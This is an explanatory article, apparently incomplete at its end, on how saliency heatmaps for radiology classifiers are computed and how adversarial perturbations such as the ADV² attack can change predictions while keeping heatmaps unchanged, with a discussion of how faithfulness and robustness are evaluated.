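# Can saliency maps stay the same while a medical AI's accuracy collapses, and can clinicians tell?

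## What does a saliency map show, and what does it mean to manipulate one?

A saliency map is a grid of scores, the same size as the image, that is meant to show how much each region mattered to an image classifier's output. It is usually displayed as a heatmap. Makers of radiology software lay these heatmaps over radiographs and scans to show doctors where the evidence for the software's finding should be. However, a heatmap can stay nearly the same when the output changes greatly. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (2024), Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered a chest radiograph so slightly that it looked the same. Its heatmap hardly changed, but the classifier's probability of atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) fell from 67.1% to 2%.

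### From pixels to a yes or no

A digital radiograph is a grid of brightness values. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which process the image in a stack of layers. The first layer slides small filters across the image, and each later layer slides filters across the previous layer's output. Each filter measures how strongly some pattern is present at each position. The last of these layers produces a set of coarse grids called feature maps, each with high values where one learned pattern occurs. In a common design, the network averages each feature map to a single number, multiplies that number by a learned weight and adds up the products. The total is the logit, the classifier's raw score for a finding, written S below. It can be any number, positive or negative.

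A logistic function turns the logit into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a logit of 2 to about 88%, and a logit of −2 to about 12%. A chest radiograph classifier typically has one logit for each finding it covers, and the developer picks a threshold above which the software reports the finding as present. In the atelectasis case, the drop in probability corresponds to a drop in the logit from about 0.7 to −3.9. Zhang, Chao and colleagues point out that these values, though called probabilities, usually do not track the actual probability of disease and come without a confidence interval.

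### Methods for computing the map

Every method described here takes a trained classifier, an image x and one chosen finding, and returns a map for that finding. The formulas don't require the classifier to predict that the finding is present, so software can draw an atelectasis map for a radiograph even when the classifier gives atelectasis a 2% probability.

**Gradient.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so that the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives of the score:

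Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

The map highlights a pixel if a tiny change in its brightness would change the score a lot. It therefore shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributed to the score. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores. Classifiers of everyday photographs usually convert these with a softmax into probabilities that sum to 1 across all classes, so the probability of one class can rise just because the scores of the others fall. Later methods differ on whether to explain the raw score or the probability.

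**Gradient times image.** Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's own value gives

Mᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

which is, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, explain, a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the pixel went to zero. The maps look sharper, though some of the sharpness may come from the picture itself. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, note that an edge in the image can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none, and that a pixel with value 0 can never light up. If the software codes black as 0, that is an awkward property for radiographs, on which air is close to black.

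**Integrated gradients.** Both formulas above break down where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. As x goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but the climb is over by x = 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input, although x is the only thing the output depends on. Their remedy is to begin at a baseline x′, for images usually an all-black picture, fade in the real image along a straight line, and accumulate the gradients of the output F on the way:

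Mᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the method returns 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in output. In general, the pixel scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. One can therefore read the map as dividing the change in output, from black picture to actual picture, among the pixels.

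**SmoothGrad.** Gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues took two versions of a photograph that a person could not tell apart, moved from one to the other in small steps, and found that the partial derivatives for a single pixel swung widely along the way. They proposed adding random noise to n copies of the image and averaging the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + e₁) + … + M(x + eₙ)]

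where each e is a fresh draw of noise. The result is the average response of the score in the neighbourhood of the image. Beyond about 50 copies the pictures changed little. They judged the improvement mostly by eye, for want of any ground truth about what a correct map would be.

**CAM and Grad-CAM.** Class activation mapping, or CAM, uses the feature maps instead of the pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, observed that in a network of the design described above, the weights that produce the logit can be applied at every position before the averaging:

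M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u,v)

Here fₖ(u,v) is the value of feature map k at position (u,v), and wₖ is its weight for the finding. Averaging the saliency map over all positions gives the logit, apart from a constant term. A region is hot if it contains patterns that count towards the finding.

CAM works only with networks that go straight from averaged feature maps to the output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed that restriction by estimating the weights from gradients:

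aₖ = average over (u,v) of ∂S/∂fₖ(u,v)

M(u,v) = ReLU(Σₖ aₖ fₖ(u,v))

The ReLU discards negative values, so regions that count against the finding do not appear. The map is as coarse as the feature maps, which are 14 × 14 cells in the networks used in the Grad-CAM paper. Software enlarges the map to fit the image, so on a picture 224 pixels wide each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels. This is why Grad-CAM heatmaps look like soft blobs. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the heatmap by a fine-grained gradient map to restore detail.

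**XRAI.** Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, found that integrated gradients can go wrong on single pixels. They built artificial two-pixel classifiers in which the slightest change to either pixel reversed the answer, and integrated gradients sometimes gave one of the two a score of zero, because the path from the baseline runs through regions far from the image where the function behaves differently. Sums over larger regions proved steadier. XRAI therefore cuts the image into overlapping segments at six scales, computes integrated gradients from both a black and a white baseline (so that dark pixels are not at a disadvantage), and scores each segment by

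gain = (sum of pixel scores in the segment) / (area of the segment)

The method adds the segment with the highest gain to the map, recomputes, and continues until it has covered the image. The order in which it adds the segments ranks their importance.

Saliency scores are usually processed again before they are displayed. Smilkov and colleagues describe the usual steps as taking absolute values, capping the scores at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels do not leave the rest black, and assigning colours. They found that these choices can greatly affect the impression the map makes. Plotting software also commonly rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, so red marks the highest score in that image, however low that score is. Comparing scores between images is doubtful even before rescaling. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis*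 (2022), a study of phone screens that used XRAI, treats the raw values of gradient-based methods as specific to one image and not comparable with another's. That is too sweeping for integrated gradients, whose raw scores add up to a change in the model's output, but rescaling removes that link.

### What radiologists do with the maps

Saliency maps are the most widely used explanation method in radiology, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising radiologists by Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues. The review cites a survey of 490 radiology studies of deep learning from 2016 to early 2021. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, and only one formally measured the quality of its explanations.

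Commercial tools show the map alongside a score. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, which *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (2025) evaluates, scores each of ten chest radiograph findings from 0 to 100 and shows its location on a heatmap or greyscale map. Primary care doctors interviewed for *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, a study of a chest radiograph triage program, found the heatmap useful for locating single abnormalities.

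Judging the software by its saliency map is a more demanding use than locating a finding. Zhang, Chao and colleagues write that radiologists often review the maps to decide whether to accept or reject what the AI has found. According to the 2026 review, the radiologist should ask whether the map highlights the right region or a label or artefact, and whether the model's confidence suits the difficulty of the case. If a classifier reports pneumonia but the map highlights a text marker in the corner, the radiologist has reason to reject the result. The review also separates plausibility, which is agreement between the map and what a clinician would expect, from faithfulness, which is agreement between the map and the computation the model performed. A radiologist at a workstation can check only plausibility. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*,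 Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) also say that the maps are offered as a safeguard, but in their own tests the maps added almost nothing to the detection of errors.

### Three ways to manipulate the output

To perturb an image, in this literature, means to make very small changes to its pixel values. The changes are not random. An attacker computes them to alter what a model does, under a limit on their size that papers write as ε. The usual limit, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, adopt, applies to the largest change at any pixel:

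max over i of |x*ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

where x* is the perturbed image. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, ε = 2 would let each pixel become at most two grey levels lighter or darker. It would let all of them do so at once, though, and a picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176.

An effective perturbation is easiest to compute with access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture and weights of both the classifier and the saliency method, which security papers call the interpreter. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither, but can train a substitute model, compute the perturbation on that, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target. Zhang, Chao and colleagues did this with a vendor's prototype whose internals they could not inspect.

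An ordinary attack on a classifier is designed only to change the prediction, but the saliency map often changes visibly too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues show an example in which the altered map would reveal the attack, and they note that researchers had proposed using maps as detectors for this reason. Their own attack lets the attacker choose both the prediction and the map. In radiology, the two most important choices are changing the prediction while keeping the original map, and keeping the prediction while changing the map. Adding a finding to the image or removing one is different, because it also changes the evidence the radiologist sees.

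| Manipulation | Image as a human sees it | Prediction | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map-preserving attack | Looks the same | Changes, for example from "atelectasis" to "no atelectasis" | Stays close to the original |
| Map-shifting attack | Looks the same | Stays the same | Moves, for example to an empty corner |
| Content tampering | A finding appears or disappears | May change, since the visible evidence has changed | May change with the finding |

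The map-preserving attack is most relevant to the practice of accepting or rejecting findings by their heatmaps. A radiologist who checks whether the heat lies over a sensible part of the lung would see it in the same sensible place before and after the attack. A map-shifting attack can instead make a correct finding look absurd.

### Scoring the damage

Researchers need one measure for the change in predictions and another for the change in maps. For predictions they mostly use the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the classifier scores a random image with the finding higher than a random image without it. Suppose two radiographs with atelectasis (positives) score 0.9 and 0.6, and three without it (negatives) score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one positive and one negative. The 0.9 is higher than all three negative scores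 and the 0.6 is higher than two, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. If an attack lowers the positive scores to 0.1 and 0.05 and raises the negative scores to 0.8 or more, the classifier ranks every pair in the wrong order and the AUC is 0.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five original scores by ten would leave it at 0.83, but with a threshold of 0.5 the software would then report every patient as clear. Many of the software's answers can therefore change even when the AUC falls only slightly.

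For maps the common measure is SSIM, the structural similarity index. It compares two images window by window:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean brightness of the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, σ₁₂ is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical images and falls as brightness, contrast or pattern diverge, but a value of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the image is unchanged. Studies of these attacks usually compare the heatmaps before and after the perturbation. Where both heatmaps are blank, the means and variances are close to zero, so the constants dominate and the window scores close to 1. Two heatmaps with large empty backgrounds can therefore have a high SSIM even if their hot spots differ somewhat.

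## Why can a prediction change while its heatmap stays the same?

A prediction depends on the logit's height, while a gradient map shows how steeply the logit rises or falls as each pixel changes. Height can change while slope stays the same, as it does along a straight ramp. Where the logit follows such a ramp, an attacker can alter the image to lower the logit without changing the gradient map.

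The Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives at that point, makes this exact. Write δ for the perturbation, a list of small changes with one entry per pixel, so that the perturbed image is x + δ. The logit then changes by

S(x + δ) − S(x) ≈ δᵀ∇S + ½ δᵀHδ

Here ∇S is the gradient, the list of all the partial derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ, and δᵀ∇S means multiplying each pixel's change by its derivative and adding up the products. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives, whose entries measure how fast each partial derivative changes as each pixel changes. The same expansion applied to the gradient gives

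∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

The changes in the logit and the gradient map both depend on H, but the logit's change also includes the term δᵀ∇S. Where H is zero, that term can still change the logit while the gradient map stays the same.

In many image classifiers, the Hessian H is zero almost everywhere. Filters and averages are linear and ReLUs are piecewise linear, so a logit computed from them is piecewise linear too. The space of possible images divides into regions, and within each region the logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that the Hessian of a network with ReLUs is all zeros. This holds for the logit but not for the probability, because the function that turns logits into probabilities is curved.

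### A linear example

Take a classifier with only one such region:

S(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The image has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Suppose the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01 and the attacker wants the same drop as in the atelectasis case, from 67.1% to 2%. The logit must then fall by 4.60, from 0.71 to −3.89.

The most effective perturbation under the limit ε darkens every pixel with a positive weight by ε and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each of these changes lowers the logit, and together they come to

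change in S = −ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = −ε × 501.76

The attacker therefore needs ε = 4.60 / 501.76 ≈ 0.0092, or about 2.3 grey levels out of 255. The gradient map's value at each pixel is |wᵢ| both before and after the attack, so the map stays exactly the same.

Such a small ε is enough because there are so many pixels. On an image of 22 × 22 pixels with the same average weight, ε would have to be 0.95, nearly the whole range from black to white. The effect also depends on the sign of each pixel's change. If each pixel became 2.3 grey levels lighter or darker at random, most of the effects would cancel. With all weights of size 0.01, the logit would typically move by about 0.02, 224 times less than under the attack. A classifier can therefore remain accurate under ordinary image noise and still fail under a perturbation of the same size.

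A deep network is harder to attack in this way than the linear example suggests. Changing every pixel by two grey levels can move an image across many boundaries between regions, and the gradient jumps at each one, which fits the wide swings that Smilkov and colleagues saw. An arbitrary attack will therefore often disturb the gradient map, so the attacker has to search for a δ that makes δᵀ∇S large and negative while keeping Hδ (or its equivalent across the boundaries) small. With 50,176 pixels to adjust, the attacker has a lot of room to search, unless the gradient points only in directions in which the logit curves strongly. Of the four saliency methods that Zhang, Wang and colleagues attacked, the gradient map was the hardest to preserve. They suggest this is because the attack itself relies on the gradient to change the prediction.

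The same two equations also allow the reverse. A δ with a small δᵀ∇S and a large Hδ barely changes the logit but changes the gradient, so an attack can use it to alter the heatmap while keeping the prediction the same.

### Maps that must add up to the output

An integrated gradients heatmap can look the same after the attack even though its scores satisfy completeness, which means that if the logit falls by 4.60, the scores must fall by 4.60 in total. For the linear classifier with a black baseline, integrated gradients give each pixel the score wᵢxᵢ, the same as gradient times image. The attack lowers that score by |wᵢ| × ε, which averages about 0.00009. A mid-grey pixel with a weight of 0.01 has a score of 0.005, so its score changes by less than 2%.

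Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that, for integrated gradients, the absolute changes in the map, added over all pixels, must be at least as large as the change in the prediction. This follows from completeness. The two maps share a baseline, so the differences between their scores add up to the change in output, and ignoring the signs cannot make the total smaller. The researchers see a conflict here for an attacker who wants to change the prediction a lot and the map only a little, but they concede that the bound may be too loose to stop an attack. In the linear example, the changes add up to exactly 4.60, the minimum allowed. The bound sets a minimum for the total but doesn't limit how thinly an attacker can spread it across the pixels.

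XRAI ranks segments by their average integrated-gradients score. If all the weights are of equal size, the attack lowers every segment's average score by 0.00009, so the ranking also stays the same. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, but in a linear classifier those gradients are identical, so averaging them changes nothing.

Class activation maps have a similar constraint at a coarser scale, since the average of a CAM map is the logit, apart from a constant. On a network to which CAM applies, Grad-CAM produces the same map with the negative cells set to zero. Suppose that the map has 14 × 14 = 196 cells, of which 20 lie over the collapsed part of the lung and have a value of 12, while the other 176 have a value of −0.57. With the constant at zero, the average is 0.71. The attack has to bring it down to −3.89, and there is more than one way to do so:

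| | 20 cells over the collapse | Other 176 cells | Average (logit) | Grad-CAM heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 12 | −0.57 | 0.71 | One hot spot |
| Every cell falls by 4.60 | 7.4 | −5.17 | −3.89 | Same spot, dimmer until rescaled |
| Only the other cells fall | 12 | −5.70 | −3.89 | Exactly the same |

In the last row, the attack adds evidence against atelectasis only in cells that Grad-CAM already leaves blank. The total falls with the logit, as the sum rule requires, but the visible part of the map does not change. These numbers show only that the sum rule allows this outcome. Only experiments can establish whether a perturbation of two grey levels can push a trained network's feature maps into one of these arrangements.

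### What rescaling hides

In the middle row of the table, the hot spot falls from 12 to 7.4, which someone using a fixed colour scale could notice. But software that rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 shows both spots in the same red. This rescaling removes any change that adds the same amount to every score or multiplies every score by the same positive factor.

A change of this kind arises when a developer maps the probability p instead of the logit. By the chain rule,

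∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × ∂S/∂xᵢ

When the predicted probability p falls from 67.1% to 2%, the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.22 to 0.02. The linear classifier's gradient map for the logit stays the same, but its map for the probability becomes about eleven times fainter everywhere. Rescaling, a common step, makes the two probability maps identical again. Taking absolute values, another common step, can similarly hide changes in integrated gradients. The attack lowers the scores slightly, which reduces the absolute values of positive scores and increases those of negative ones. In a map with equal shares of both, these changes largely cancel, so the total of the absolute values hardly changes.

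A map's raw values can help show whether an object is present. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this on everyday photographs by drawing maps for a classifier's top five answers. A map scored a hit if its highest point lay on the named object, or if its highest value fell below a threshold and the object was absent. Grad-CAM was right in 70.58% of cases, against 60.30% for an older method. To draw boxes around objects, however, they kept everything above 15% of each map's own maximum, so a box stays in place however faint the map becomes. Checking the highest value against a threshold of 10 would catch the attack in the middle row of the table but miss the one in the last row.

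### Which finding the map is for

All the maps so far are for atelectasis, both before and after the attack. A developer could instead have the software draw the map for whatever the classifier now predicts. For a single yes-or-no finding, the score for "no atelectasis" is −S. Its gradient is the old gradient with the signs reversed, so a gradient map that ignores signs is the same for both answers. But a Grad-CAM map that followed the prediction would change drastically, because reversing the signs in the table blanks the 20 hot cells and lights up the other 176. Selvaraju and colleagues propose such reversed maps as a separate kind of explanation that highlights the regions whose removal would make the model more confident of the original class.

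When a classifier has many classes, the choice of which class to map can decide whether a result looks like a success or a failure. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the classifier assigned a probability above 99.99% to "airliner". The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰. They then drew Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat, which still located the animals, and reported this as robustness to adversarial noise. Zhang, Chao and colleagues would count an unchanged map after a collapsed prediction as a fault.

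The linear argument doesn't explain how an attacker could preserve a map drawn for the predicted class. A linear classifier with one set of weights per class has one fixed gradient map per class, so when the prediction changes from boxer to airliner, the map changes too. Making the airliner's map look like the boxer's old one requires curvature in the classifier, or a mapping method that uses something other than the gradient. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also successfully attacked MASK, a method that explains the current prediction by finding the parts of the image it depends on. Drawing the map for the predicted class therefore doesn't guarantee protection.

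Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, avoid the issue by always mapping the predicted class and forbidding their attacker to change it, so the two conventions coincide. When the class can change, the convention affects how well a map scores. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, says that tests of saliency maps depend partly on whether the tester tracks the model's confidence in the predicted class or in the true one. Radiology software could also draw maps only for findings above its reporting threshold. The atelectasis map would then disappear once the probability fell to 2%, and a map-preserving attack would mislead mainly by raising a low score and displaying a heatmap in a plausible place.

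### Should the map have changed?

Zhang, Chao and colleagues set two conditions for a trustworthy saliency map, sensitivity and robustness. Sensitivity means that when a change to the image substantially alters the prediction, the map changes accordingly. Robustness means that when a change to the image affects neither its content nor the prediction, the map stays the same. They think a map should meet these conditions as well as agree with the prediction on a single image.

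Research on written explanations has a similar requirement. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a test that Wiegreffe and colleagues devised for models that produce an answer and an explanation at the same time. The tester adds increasingly strong random noise to the input and records the noise levels at which answers flip and explanations lose quality. If the explanation is tied to the answer, both should become unstable at the same levels, which Wiegreffe and colleagues treat as a necessary condition for faithfulness. The linear classifier's gradient map would fail this test, because noise strong enough to flip the answers would leave the map unchanged.

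The reply is that a gradient map was never a map of the prediction. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write that it explains a variation of the function's value and not the value itself. Their example is a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. The flowers light up in the gradient map, because changing those pixels to reveal more of the bird would raise the score for "rooster", although flowers are no evidence of a rooster. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) reaches the same conclusion through algebra. It expands the function around a point a tiny step away from the image:

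f(x) = f(ξ) + Σ δ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

where ξ is the nearby point and δ, here a single number, is the size of the step. Almost the whole output sits in f(ξ), which the heatmap does not distribute among the pixels. In the linear example, nearly all of the 0.71 is in that term before the attack, and nearly all of the −3.89 after it.

Samek and colleagues use this point to argue for a different method from gradient maps, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer and divides all of it among the pixels. They tested both methods on 5,040 photographs by overwriting 9 × 9 patches with random values, starting with the patches that each map ranked highest. The network's score fell much faster when they followed the LRP maps, so those maps were better at finding what the prediction depended on. But LRP would not satisfy Zhang, Chao and colleagues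 on the linear example. When b is zero, it gives each pixel the score wᵢxᵢ, as integrated gradients do, and the attack changes that score by the same 0.00009.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) defend constancy more directly in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. They consider it reasonable for a map to stay the same throughout a linear region, since the output responds to each pixel in the same way everywhere in it. They call this weak dependence on the input. They also consider completeness reasonable, meaning that the output can be recovered from the map and the image together. They prove that no saliency map can have both properties for piecewise-linear functions in general, because a linear function of n pixels has n weights and a constant, while a map contains only n numbers.

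Their example shows what a map gives up by changing with the output. Take a function of two inputs that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) give:

| Input | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 10 | 6 |

All three points lie in the region where the output responds three times as strongly to x₁ as to x₂. But x₂ scores higher than x₁ at the first point, the same at the second, and lower at the third, because a different share of the path from the baseline lies in the lower region each time. This map changes whenever the output does and would do well on sensitivity, but anyone using it to see what the output currently responds to would be wrong at (1.5, 1.5).

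As a remedy, Srinivas and Fleuret propose keeping scores beyond the one for each pixel. For a network with ReLUs, the output is exactly the sum of gradient times image and a second set of terms for the network's constants, such as b in the linear example. Keeping both sets satisfies both properties. To draw a picture, however, they rescale each part to run from 0 to 1 before adding the parts, so the output can no longer be recovered from the heatmap.

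The linear example is a problem for both sides. Its map fails the sensitivity criterion even though it describes everything about the classifier except b. Someone with the signed weights and both images could multiply each weight by the change in its pixel and add the results to get −4.60, the exact fall in the logit. PSC, the correlation Zhang, Chao and colleagues use to score sensitivity, is undefined here because one of the two quantities it compares never varies. A map of each pixel's contribution would also have trouble meeting the criterion. The fall came from all 50,176 pixels, about 0.00009 each, so a contribution map that met a demand for visible change by showing a new hot spot would be unfaithful to the classifier.

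The defence also has a weakness, because a linear classifier's gradient map is the same for every patient, whether or not the radiograph shows a collapsed lobe. The map correctly describes the classifier, but it doesn't help a radiologist decide whether to accept a finding for a particular patient. Maps from deep networks do vary between patients, because the gradients differ across regions of input space, but the same objection applies within each region. The sensitivity criterion is therefore a sound test of whether a map can be used to check a prediction, but a poor test of whether it correctly describes the model's computation.

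The fault may lie with the classifier rather than the heatmap. The perturbed radiograph still shows the atelectasis, so a radiologist would say that the classifier failed when its output dropped to 2%. A heatmap that stays over the collapsed lobe still marks the disease where the radiologist would, and Selvaraju and colleagues interpret their own result in a similar way. Sundararajan and colleagues chose to define good saliency maps by axioms because no empirical test they could think of separated a saliency method's errors from the model's errors or from artefacts of altering the data. An attacked radiograph presents the same problem, since the unchanged map and the wrong answer come from the same network.

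### Stable maps and faithful maps

Much of the research on saliency maps aims to make them more stable, and the Taylor argument shows why this can work against sensitivity. Chen and colleagues derive a bound on how far a perturbation can upset the ranking of two pixels in a gradient map. If Hᵢ and Hⱼ describe how the scores of pixels i and j change with the image, then the gap between the two scores, averaged along the path to the perturbed image, is at least

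(original gap) − ½ ε ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖

where ε now limits the overall length of the perturbation. As the Hessian shrinks to zero, the ranking becomes impossible to disturb. This is welcome if the danger is a map-shifting attack. But the bound applies to perturbations that change the prediction as well, so the flatter the gradient field, the less the map can react to a reversed answer. The linear classifier is the extreme case, with perfect robustness and no sensitivity at all.

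*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports a related trade-off in trained networks. Adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training set, made gradient maps sparser and steadier relative to changes in the input, but could make them less steady relative to changes in the model's output. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) shows that SmoothGrad's averaging over noise can make maps depend much less on which images the network was trained on, while moving them further from the plain gradient map. That paper uses "fidelity" to mean closeness to the plain map, which is a narrower standard than faithfulness to the network's computation. *φ-Table* (2025), citing earlier work, adds that smoothing and robust training can make explanations more stable without necessarily keeping them faithful.

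*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that requiring robustness should help researchers find the interpretations that reflect the model's actual reasoning, because without it several competing interpretations of the same behaviour can coexist. It acknowledges that the result depends on how researchers measure faithfulness. The argument is persuasive when the map changes but the model's behaviour doesn't, since at most one of the maps can be right. It is less persuasive for map-preserving attacks, which change the prediction while the map stays stable.

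Whether a map "stayed the same" depends on how similarity is measured. Chen and colleagues compare two altered versions of one saliency map. The version closer to the original in overall distance shared only 36% of the original's 50 highest-scoring pixels, while the more distant version shared 92%. A radiologist looks at the hot spots, so overall distance is not a reliable guide to whether two maps look the same to a person.

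Faithfulness also has several definitions. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) sorts them by whether they penalise missing a feature that matters, highlighting one that doesn't, or both. After the attack on the linear classifier, a heatmap with a single hot spot fails to explain the changed prediction under a definition that penalises missing features, because it leaves out tens of thousands of pixels that contributed to the change. It can still pass one that penalises only highlighting irrelevant features, since the highlighted pixels did contribute.

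*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that choosing between such standards requires reasons from outside the mathematics. It considers what the explanation is supposed to explain, which rules govern its disclosure, and what purpose the disclosure serves. Its worked example is a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo for choosing the reasons to give in adverse action notices, the letters that tell people why a lender turned them down. In radiology, people use the same map for different purposes. A developer who wants to know which pixels a classifier responds to can accept a gradient map that ignores the level of the output. A radiologist who uses the map to decide whether to accept a finding needs it to differ between sound and unsound predictions, so the objection of Zhang, Chao and colleagues applies to that use even when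 the saliency method computes its formula correctly.

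## How are images made that change the prediction but not the heatmap?

Ordinary attacks often move the heatmap, so many people believed that having a person inspect it adds some security. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested that belief in 2020.

Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, give a medical example in which the saliency maps did change. They trained a convolutional network to detect tumour cells in 2,035 small patches of stained breast tissue, and it reached an AUC of 0.96. They then computed perturbations to reverse its answers, without trying to preserve the saliency maps. Every attack succeeded, even when each pixel's stored value changed by at most one step. A single perturbation computed on the training images also reversed the answer for 319 of 376 new tumour patches. The same kind of attack had no such effect on a pathologist, who labelled 20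 tumour patches and their perturbed versions, each shown twice. The pathologist recognised 17 and 18 of the originals, and 18 of the perturbed patches both times.

In the examples that Foote and colleagues show, the gradient maps changed clearly. The highlighted areas moved away from the tumour cells when the network missed a tumour, and towards the normal cells when it classified a tumour-free patch as tumour. The evidence is a few pictures, each showing the new map beside the old one, with no similarity score. A pathologist using the software would see only the new map, and would have to notice from the tissue alone that the wrong cells were highlighted.

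### A search with two goals

Zhang, Wang and colleagues called their attack ADV². It makes the heatmap part of what the attacker optimises. Let f(x*) be the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen class for the perturbed image x*, g(x*) the saliency map of that image, and m the map the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the x* that minimises

−log f(x*) + λ × Σᵢ (gᵢ(x*) − mᵢ)²

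while changing no pixel by more than ε. The first term is the prediction loss. It is 4.6 when the classifier gives the chosen class a probability of 1%, and only 0.01 when the probability is 99%. The second term is the map loss, which grows as the current map departs from m. For a map-preserving attack, m is the map of the original image. The number λ sets how much a difference in the map counts against progress on the prediction. With λ at zero this is an ordinary attack, and with a very large λ the search would protect the map and neglect the prediction. The researchers set ε at 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 8 grey levels out of 255. That is more than three times the change that reversed the linear classifier in the previous section.

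ADV² finds x* using projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard procedure for ordinary attacks. The program calculates how changing each pixel would affect the total loss, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has left the range allowed by ε. It repeats this several hundred times. An image can meet both goals because a map constrains the prediction only loosely, but finding one requires derivatives of the prediction and of the map, which makes ADV² a white-box attack.

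### Why each saliency method needed its own version

The same search often failed when the researchers applied it directly, because saliency methods differ in how their maps depend on the pixels. So they adapted the search to one representative method from each of four families.

For gradient maps, the second derivatives of a network with ReLUs are zero almost everywhere, so the search can't use them to anticipate the jumps in the map at the boundaries between linear regions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLU's abrupt change of slope with a smooth curve when calculating derivatives, which gave the search a direction to follow.

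The basic search works unchanged on CAM because CAM's feature maps respond to the pixels in much the same way as the prediction does. It also works on Grad-CAM, because the feature maps respond to small changes in the image even though the weights hardly do.

Real-time image saliency (RTS) trains a second network to draw the saliency map in a single pass. During training, this network learns to mark the parts of an image that are enough for the classifier's prediction and without which the prediction fails. After training, it no longer uses the classifier and relies on its own encoder to extract features from the image. Searches for an attack image that targeted only the finished map were often ineffective, so the attack adds a third term to the loss, which pulls the encoder's features towards those of the class the attacker has chosen.

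MASK finds its map by search rather than by formula. For each image, it looks for a small area that lowers the probability of the current prediction when replaced with noise. An exact attack would have to repeat this search after every small change to the image. ADV² instead keeps an estimate of the mask and alternates between improving the estimate and changing the image. Each change to the image accounts for how the mask will shift in response. The researchers compare this to a game in which the leader plans around the follower's next move.

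### Results on photographs and skin lesions

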